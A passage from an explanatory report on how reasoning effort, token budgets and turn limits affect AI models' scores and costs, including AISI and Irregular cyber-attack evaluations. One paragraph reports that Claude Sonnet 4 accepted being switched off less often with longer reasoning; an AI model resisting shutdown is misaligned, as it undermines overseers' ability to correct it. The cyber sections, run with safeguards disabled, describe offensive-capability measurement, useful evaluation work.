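Developers offer two main ways to control reasoning. An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, tells the model roughly how much to think, while a thinking budget sets a maximum in tokens. The effect of an effort setting can be large, as Du and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 show:

| Effort | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 26.0% |
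| Low | 1,603 | 75.0% |
| Medium | 4,692 | 86.0% |
| High | 10,018 | 88.5% |
| Extra high | 13,271 | 90.0% |

Going from low to medium effort tripled the output and added 11 points, while going from medium to extra high nearly tripled it again but added only four. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found similar diminishing returns in every model family it examined that had several effort levels, and in some cases more thinking lowered accuracy.

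Effort labels don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens. At high effort, GPT-5.4 averaged 3,267 tokens on the same benchmark, about a third of GPT-5.5's figure. Default effort levels also differ. Moon found that GPT-5.6 models used medium effort when a request didn't specify a level, while Anthropic's documentation gave high as the default for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Two models tested "at default settings" may therefore have run at different effort levels.

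Moon also compared Sonnet 5 with and without an explicit request for high effort, using 30 competition mathematics problems and five calls per problem in each condition. The documented effort level was the same in both, but calls with the explicit request cost about 15% more on average, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Accuracy was 92.7% with the request and 91.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every pair of calls, Moon ran the one with the explicit request first, so the order may have contributed to the cost difference.

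Many benchmarks combine these controls. *MathConstraint* (2026) set most models that had effort levels to the highest one, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, and set no thinking budget for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also gave every model an overall limit of 16,384 tokens. Readers can't tell from these settings which model did the most reasoning.

Software can enforce a hard token limit by cutting off the output, but the model may not plan for it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens with thinking turned on, and the model used them all on thinking and never reached an answer. The task budgets that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 are softer limits, meant to help the model decide where to use its tokens over a long run.

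A higher limit also doesn't have to raise spending. With thinking turned off, Verma tested the same model on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems:

| Maximum output tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The 1,024-token limit cut off only about three answers. Raising it to 10,000 would leave all the others unchanged, so average token use could rise only a little. McFadyen and colleagues' agents also rarely reached their limit on SWE-Bench Pro.

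A higher effort setting, unlike a higher limit, is a request for more reasoning. From medium to high effort, GPT-5.4's output on OckBench rose by 66% on coding problems and 79% on science problems, but its overall average rose only from 3,177 tokens to 3,267 because its average on mathematics fell from 3,235 to 659. Du and colleagues leave runs that ended in an error out of the token averages, and the high-effort figures are consistent with each other only if they left out a substantial number. If those runs were long, the true increase was larger.

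### Three ways to count an agent run

The amount the model writes matters most for a single answer, but rereading matters more for an agent, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and each step adds another 2,000 to the history, 500 from the model and 1,500 from a tool. After 100 steps, the agent has handled about 200,000 tokens of new text. However, the model read 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the hundredth, for a total of 10.1 million.

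If the provider caches everything that the model has read before, the counts are:

| What the tester counts | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Output only | 50,000 |
| Output and new input | 250,000 |
| Everything, including cached input | 10.15 million |

The same run is 200 times larger by the last measure than by the first. At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $52 without caching. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, it would cost about $7, excluding any fee for storing the text. A "10-million-token run" could be a fairly ordinary agent session, or a very large amount of reasoning if the tester counted only output tokens.

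The proportions vary between real runs. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes one run in which GPT-4.1 took 28 turns and read 380,000 input tokens, while its other 17 runs averaged 62,000.

Rereading also limits how much additional work a larger total budget allows. If the history keeps growing, total tokens rise roughly with the square of the number of steps. In this example, 100 steps use 10.15 million tokens, so raising the limit about fivefold, to 50 million, would allow only about 220 steps.

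This reduces the effect of a new tokenizer on the number of steps. If the new tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens for every text, 50 million tokens would allow about 190 steps, 14% fewer than before, even though they would hold 26% less text. With compaction, the number of steps might change even less, because the history never exceeds a fixed number of tokens. But the scaffold would have to summarise sooner, and less of the original text would fit in the model's context.

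### How much computation a token takes

Even if two models had the same tokenizer, their tokens could take different amounts of computation. A common approximation is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers it learned in training. In symbols, a model with *N* active parameters that processes *T* tokens performs about

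*C* ≈ 2*NT*

operations. The word "active" matters because some large models use only part of their network for each token.

Du and colleagues' results for two open Qwen3.5 models show how much the choice of unit can matter. The smaller model has 9 billion parameters, and the larger has 397 billion but uses 17 billion for each token.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
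| Output tokens per problem | 116,222 | 26,178 |
| Estimated operations per problem | 2.1 quadrillion | 0.9 quadrillion |
| Output cost for all 200 problems | $3.50 | $12.30 |

The larger model uses nearly twice as many operations per token, but it wrote so much less that it needed under half as many in total. It still cost more than three times as much, perhaps because a provider has to keep all 397 billion parameters in memory. The operations estimate leaves out work that grows with the length of the text, so it probably understates the smaller model's total by more, since that model wrote more.

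The chip time per token also depends on how many requests the provider handles at once. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model on one type of chip, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the chip serves a single request as when it serves 70. The number of operations per token would be about the same.

### When the cheaper model costs more

A model with a lower listed price can cost more to run than a model with a higher one if it does more reasoning. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford, compared the running costs of every pair of eight reasoning models on each of nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. It defined listed price as the sum of a model's input and output prices per million tokens. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed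 price cost more to run.

A revised version in May 2026 covered 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents, and Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons. These figures from the first version show how they can happen:

| Model | Listed price | Thinking tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 209 million | $643 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 92 million | $1,169 |
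| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34 million | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24 million | $768 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered one competition problem correctly and wrote explanations of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens beforehand and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much, despite its lower price per token.

To test whether thinking was the main cause, the researchers recalculated every bill without the charge for thinking tokens. The average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs of models. The revised version, which includes agents, also attributes much of the difference in cost to the number of turns. The cost of a single question is even harder to predict, because the number of thinking tokens one model used on the same question varied by up to 9.7-fold between runs.

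Moon notes that the study ran each model at only one reasoning setting, and that a different setting might have changed the order. Moon also notes that the study analysed cost separately from accuracy, even though a model that costs more may solve more of the tasks.

*RealityBench* found in October 2026 that some newer models with higher token prices cost less to run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's output price was about twice that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but answering all 1,378 questions cost $0.73 with Gemini and $8.67 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek used an average of 4,903 thinking tokens per question, while Gemini used none.

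### Choosing a common measure

Using one tokenizer to count every model's text would remove one source of error. Roberts and colleagues suggest converting each model's count into the equivalent for a fixed reference, such as Llama 3's tokenizer on essays. OpenRouter already uses a simpler method, counting every four ordinary keyboard characters as one token. This works well for comparing prompts and visible answers, but nobody outside the model's developer can apply it to hidden reasoning. A tester could scale the reported token total by the ratio found on visible text, though the ratio may differ for hidden reasoning.

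Counting characters has the same limitation. It is easy to reproduce and reasonable for comparing English texts, but it can mislead across languages because, as *M-GATE* points out, a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter.

Separate counts for new input, cached input, reasoning and visible output are more useful for agents. Readers can use them to recalculate a total under a different rule or price, although one model's token still isn't equal to another's. In the earlier example, these counts would help keep readers from mistaking all 10 million tokens for reasoning. When a provider combines reasoning with visible output, the tester should say so and label any split as an estimate.

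Dollar costs include hidden reasoning and account for differences between tokenizers, so they are the best single measure for a customer comparing bills. In the clinical security study, GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens as Claude, but its runs cost only 2.25 times as much. The researchers preferred to compare costs because the two companies count tokens differently. Costs still depend on each company's prices and discounts, and prices fall over time, so a dollar figure needs a date and the token counts behind it.

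For open models, testers can also estimate how many operations a model performed, because the developers publish the number of parameters and outsiders can count every token. Of these measures, this one is closest to the computation a model used. It isn't available for most leading closed models, whose developers keep the sizes secret, so Du and colleagues had to assume that closed models in the same tier, such as Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, were the same size. Those assumed sizes are adequate for a bubble chart, but they can't be used to tell which model used more computation.

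## Raising token and turn limits in cyber tests

Token counts are hard to compare between models, but testers can still use them to measure how one model's score changes when its limit is raised. Until late 2025, testers of hacking skills had little reason to raise limits. Extra budget rarely changed results, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, because many models stalled early. They lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so a longer run usually cost more and ended in the same failure.

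AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, published evidence against this assumption in March 2026. They had raised the limits for models released before and during November 2025.

### Fifty million tokens or 1,000 turns

Each organization used some of its own unpublished tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method to keep long runs going.

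Older and newer models both scored higher with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more at the highest budgets. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the first success came only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

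Single runs were fairly cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which suggests that most runs ended well short of the limit. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and a few tasks came close to $100 per run. Repetition makes the testing expensive. AISI's full suite has 96 narrow tasks, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so five attempts at each would cost about $4,800 per model at $10 a run. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

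The samples were large enough to show that scores rise with budget, but AISI warns that they were too small to give precise success rates. More runs could shift the curves and the points where they level off. AISI also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the gain depends at least partly on the model. But compaction may suit some models better than others, and separating the two effects would require runs with and without compaction.

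The experiment included only cyber tasks. AISI points to results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which suggest that the gains may not hold for all software engineering. They may not hold for all security work either. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report in *Beyond Success Rate* that agents investigating attacks for a defender depend less on raw reasoning budget and more on disciplined tool use and choosing the right data to examine.

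### The Last Ones at 100 million tokens

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a specific skill. The Last Ones, the simulated attack that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, has 32 stages. AISI calls these stages "steps", but one can take many exchanges between the agent and its environment.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results from runs limited to 100 million tokens each. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, doing so in three of ten runs, and it completed 22 stages on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit, so three in ten is a lower bound.

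AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The average number of stages completed is a more sensitive measure because it counts progress in runs that stop partway, so it can show an effect of budget even for a model that never finishes.

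AISI ran the older models Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times each up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each up to 100 million. A change in the slope of their curves at 10 million tokens could therefore come from the change in the number of runs.

A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85, an Opus 4.6 run could have included at most about 1.4 million output tokens, even if all input was billed at the cached price. Nearly all the other tokens came from the model rereading earlier text.

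GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to stage 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a curve like this can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular stage or the ability to sustain a long attack. A better scaffold might help the model sustain an attack, but might not help if it lacked the skill.

AISI also still tests its narrow tasks with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the suite can no longer measure how long a task they can handle. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without it. The cap is therefore useful for ranking models but provides little evidence of their limits. It also understates recent models' abilities the most, since AISI found that they gain more from extra tokens than older models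 do.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The earlier ranges contained a deliberate route for the model to find, and this one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

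| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token cap from the March experiment. Its fastest run cost an estimated $50, or about 22 million tokens at the median run's average price. With a 10-million-token cap, the model would therefore probably have scored zero, although it succeeded in every run.

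AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the scores don't measure what a member of the public would get. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the range as designed would probably have taken more tokens.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures remain ambiguous. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget could not raise the two Astra models' scores, which were already perfect, so finding their limits would take a harder range. The newer model's median cost, however, was about two fifths of the older one's.

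### Cost per success

Irregular proposes combining score and cost in one figure, the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and each costs $1, someone who keeps trying can expect to pay $100 for a success. Many attackers could afford that, even though a score of 1% sounds like near-total failure.

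Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two measured examples:

| Turn limit | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs cost less because they stop when they reach the goal, while many failed runs continue to the limit. On the second task, failed runs account for nearly all of the $965.

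Success rates this low are hard to measure. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and at $40.18 per run, the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

The measure suits an attacker who can retry freely or try many targets. Irregular says it is less useful when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off that route of attack, because the chance of succeeding within a few tries then matters more. Because prices change, Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well.

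Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had earlier defined a similar measure for a single problem. If one attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, and the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average. The cost-of-pass is therefore

*v* = *C*/*R*.

For one task, cost-of-pass equals Irregular's measure, but the two can differ over a whole benchmark. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model solves one task half the time and another 1% of the time. After 100 attempts at each, the tester has spent $200 and recorded about 51 successes, for a pooled figure of $3.92 per success. The cost-of-pass is $2 for the first task and $100 for the second, an average of $51. If the model never solved the second task, the pooled figure would rise only to $4, while the average cost-of-pass would become infinite.

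Erol and colleagues keep the average cost finite by giving a human expert any problem the expert can solve more cheaply. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average cost was $15.33 per problem when the only model available was the small Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 when it was OpenAI's o3-mini. Llama's tokens were cheaper, but it solved too few problems for that to help. These are early models, and the study covers short questions, not agents.

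Neither measure gives a usable number when a model never succeeds. For those tasks, Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 means much more than one after $2. Irregular didn't follow this advice in its recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on the FrontierCyber benchmark, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no token limit, turn limit or spending for the 140 challenges Astra didn't solve, so readers can't tell how hard Irregular tried.

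Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's at the same price per token. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, which can be far larger than the cost of successful ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports Sol's cost per success, which includes failed runs and was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

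### Choosing a cap

Cost per success also depends on the token cap. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at one hard task and pays $1 per million tokens. Five attempts succeed after 4 million tokens, 25 after 8 million, ten after 20 million and five after 45 million. The other 55 never succeed and run until they reach the cap.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
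| 2 million tokens | 0 | $200 | none to divide by |
| 5 million | 5 | $495 | $99 |
| 10 million | 30 | $920 | $31 |
| 25 million | 40 | $1,920 | $48 |
| 50 million | 45 | $3,395 | $75 |
| 100 million | 45 | $6,145 | $137 |

With a very low cap, the tester pays for 100 attempts and stops them all before any can succeed. Raising the cap to 10 million tokens lets 30 of them succeed. Beyond that, most of the extra money goes to attempts that are stuck. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their own difficult tasks fell and then rose as the cap increased. The rise can be steep. If all the successes on Irregular's $965 task had come within the first $10 of a run, a $10 cap would have cut the cost per success to less than $240.

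AISI suggests looking for the lowest point on this curve to estimate capability without overspending. That works for estimating what a success would cost someone who chose the cap well, but it is a poor way to find the model's highest score. In the table, the cap at the lowest point gives a score of 30%, but the model can reach 45%.

The same problem arises with any smooth curve. Cost per success falls while each new success costs less than the average so far, and rises once new successes cost more. The two costs are equal at the lowest point, so the model must still be gaining successes there. In AISI's example, a model's score climbs from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If the score rises evenly with each doubling of the token budget and nearly every run uses its whole budget, cost per success is lowest at a cap of just under 3 million tokens, where the model scores about 8%.

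Pooling tasks can hide the hardest ones. The Last Ones has no successes below 30 million tokens. If a tester combined it with many easier tasks, the cheapest cap for the whole set might be far lower, and a low pooled cost would not show that one task was impossible at that cap.

METR (2026) distinguishes two measures. The first is a model's score once further spending barely raises it, which has no clear value if the score keeps climbing. The second is the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which measures efficiency and exists only for models that can reach that score.

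To find a model's highest score, a tester has to go well past the cap with the lowest cost per success and check that the score has stopped rising, even though most of the extra money will go to failed attempts. As with McFadyen and colleagues' score curves, the tester can also use the same long runs to calculate the cost per success at every lower cap. This is less reliable if the model knows its limit, since it might work differently with 10 million tokens than with 50 million.

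## Testing whether scores have stopped rising on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI looked for the point at which scores stop rising on seven benchmarks. In their main experiment, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test hacking, they reused runs that AISI had already collected from a partly different group of models.

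| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 100 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Narrow hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million |
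| The Last Ones | One long simulated attack | 1 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, each model ran every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, it received the same message after every submission ("Your answer has been saved"). In the other, it was told whether its answer was correct. On HealthBench, where a judge model marks answers against criteria written by physicians, it was told how many points it had earned.

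In both conditions, the software then prompted the model to refine its answer or try a very different approach, up to 999 submissions. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model that can keep answering would eventually guess right. All the models used the same simple scaffold, with compaction for long runs.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

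The researchers compared each final score with the score at the largest budget that published tests commonly allow. Tests on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or turns, so they estimated how many tokens their own runs had used at the point where those limits would have stopped the runs.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain in points, with spread across models | Gain per tenfold increase |
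|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain, before rounding, by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. TerminalBench's gain was small mainly because the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget. Adjusted this way, its scores rose faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The HealthBench score hardly moved even though the budget grew 625-fold.

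Each FrontierMath task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain on that benchmark is less than 1.5 tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam normally accept one answer, so part of the gain comes from letting the model answer again.

### A measure of flattening

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*B*) is the score at budget *B*, the growth at the cap is

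*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a model scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.9% with 10 million, *g* is 0.9/0.301, or 3.0 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth weak when *g* is below 1, so this curve still counts as rising, although it would look almost flat on a plot.

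| Benchmark | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|
| TerminalBench | All six |
| Cyber CTFs | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | Most of the newer models, but not Opus 4 or GPT-5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6 without feedback; Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions; Opus 4.5 only without feedback; Opus 4.6 only with it |
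| HealthBench | None |

The threshold corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points in the last doubling. With five runs of each of 100 tasks, that is 1.5 runs out of 500, so it takes two successes in that doubling, rather than one, for a curve to count as rising. Chance could therefore explain the odd pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, where feedback seems to flatten one Opus model's curve and keep another's rising. On FrontierMath, which has only 60 runs per model in each condition, one late success raises the slope by 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

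### What a flat curve can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 500 independent runs and none of them succeeds for the first time during the last doubling. The true gain could still be positive even though the measured gain is zero. If a share *p* of all runs would first succeed in that range, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The 95% upper bound on the gain is therefore about 0.6 percentage points, or 2.0 points per tenfold increase.

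That is twice the researchers' threshold, so even 500 runs without a late success can't show that growth is weak by their definition. Showing that would take about 1,000 runs. With FrontierMath's 60 runs, the upper bound would be about 16 points per tenfold increase.

The 500 runs are also not fully independent, because they consist of five runs at each of 100 tasks. This matters when the tester wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks outside the benchmark. If runs at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five of them count as about 1.7 runs at separate tasks under Bay and Yearick's formula. The 500 runs then count as 167, and the upper bound rises to 6 points per tenfold increase.

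Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, propose a formal test for a plateau. They take the change in each task's success rate between one budget and the next, then calculate a lower bound on the average gain:

*C* = *d* − 1.645 × *σ* × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *d* is the average change, *σ* is its standard error, *n* is the number of tasks tested, and *N* is the number in the whole benchmark. If the lower bound is above zero, the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. The plateau is the budget after which no increase brings a significant gain. In one example, the open model Qwen3-235B attempted 189 of 1,909 search tasks, with limits on the length of its history. Its gains were significant up to 112,000 tokens, but the gain from 112,000 to 128,000 was not.

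It is easy to find a plateau with this test when the sample is small, because real gains often fail to reach significance. Suppose that at a larger budget, 9% of the 189 tasks go from failure to success and 6% go the other way. The average gain is 3 points and the lower bound is −1.4, so the result counts as a plateau, but the corresponding upper bound is 7.4 points. A tester needs an upper bound close to zero to claim a ceiling.

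### Flat curves with other causes

Even a precisely measured flat curve may come from the test's setup. The records of how runs ended help to find the cause:

| Benchmark | Feedback | Solved | Repeated answers | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | No | | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| | Yes | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| HealthBench | No | | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | Yes | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | | 98.1% | 1.9% |
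| | Yes | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| | Yes | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | No | | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| | Yes | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

Without feedback, a run continued even after a right answer, so the "solved" column is blank. With feedback, a HealthBench run counted as solved only if it earned full marks, and none did.

A run ended when the judge model found at least three repeated answers in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended this way. Only 2% used all 5 million tokens, so a flat curve near the cap mostly shows that few runs were still going. The judge could also stop a run too soon, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that its strictness may vary between benchmarks.

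Feedback can keep a run productive for longer, because it shows the model that the answer it would otherwise keep giving is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, models achieved 90% of their gain from resubmitting by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. Scores with feedback are realistic for a programmer who has good tests, but less so for someone asking an expert question, who usually can't tell the model which answers are wrong.

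Time limits can have the same effect as repeated answers. In this experiment, the software ended any tool call that lasted more than three minutes, and a program submitted for FrontierMath had 30 seconds to produce its answer. A model whose method needed an hour of calculation would fail no matter how many tokens it had. Readers often can't check for such limits in published results. Of 61 sources reporting earlier tests on these benchmarks, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit, and 93% no turn cap.

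An agent may also stop early because its scaffold doesn't tell it how much budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro different limits on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online:

| Searches allowed | Average searches used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
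| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck. When the researchers added a note giving the remaining budget after each tool result, accuracy rose to 12.8% with a limit of 10 and 14.6% with a limit of 100. These gains are close in size to the variation between repeated experiments, but the note helped all three models on all three sets of search questions.

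A fault in the scaffold can even make extra spending look harmful. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-cost models on 100 programming problems. With a larger budget, a model wrote three programs and then chose one to submit, and the average score was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. But in many cases the choosing step had returned no usable choice, so the system had submitted nothing. When the researchers rescored the same runs using the first available program in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost.

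### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Sometimes the model itself does worse with more reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probabilities, and then ask for the number of fruits, which was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions.

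The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt specified an amount of reasoning. In the natural version, the prompt set no amount, and the researchers ranked five answers to the same question from shortest to longest. DeepSeek R1's steep fall in accuracy appeared only in the natural version, where long reasoning may be a sign that the model was already having trouble with the question. Bai and colleagues' coding agents likewise often used more tokens because they were stuck. Opus 4's accuracy also fell in the controlled version, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

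The effect depends on the task and the model. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the controlled counting questions, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding other students' grades to the prompt as examples largely corrected this.

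Reasoning length can also change the results of safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers, and this fell to 47% with more reasoning, although most models' answers to such questions changed little.

Later work also found losses. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six models' accuracy at successive points in their reasoning. Accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, depending on the model. Part of that gap is probably an artifact, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes such wasteful reasoning from harmful reasoning, which turns a right answer into a wrong one.

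Extra reasoning also doesn't reliably help with questions that depend mainly on knowledge, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). This may be one reason the HealthBench curves are flat.

McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't show such a decline. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It didn't lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Li, Ming and colleagues started fresh runs at every budget, so their curves could fall, and several did. Individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. The researchers attribute these switches partly to chance and partly to the growing history interfering with the agent's reasoning.

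### One long run or ten shorter ones

A curve for single runs can also be flat while the same tokens would achieve more in several runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's token cap among ten runs instead of using it for one, the average score rose on all five main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
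| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

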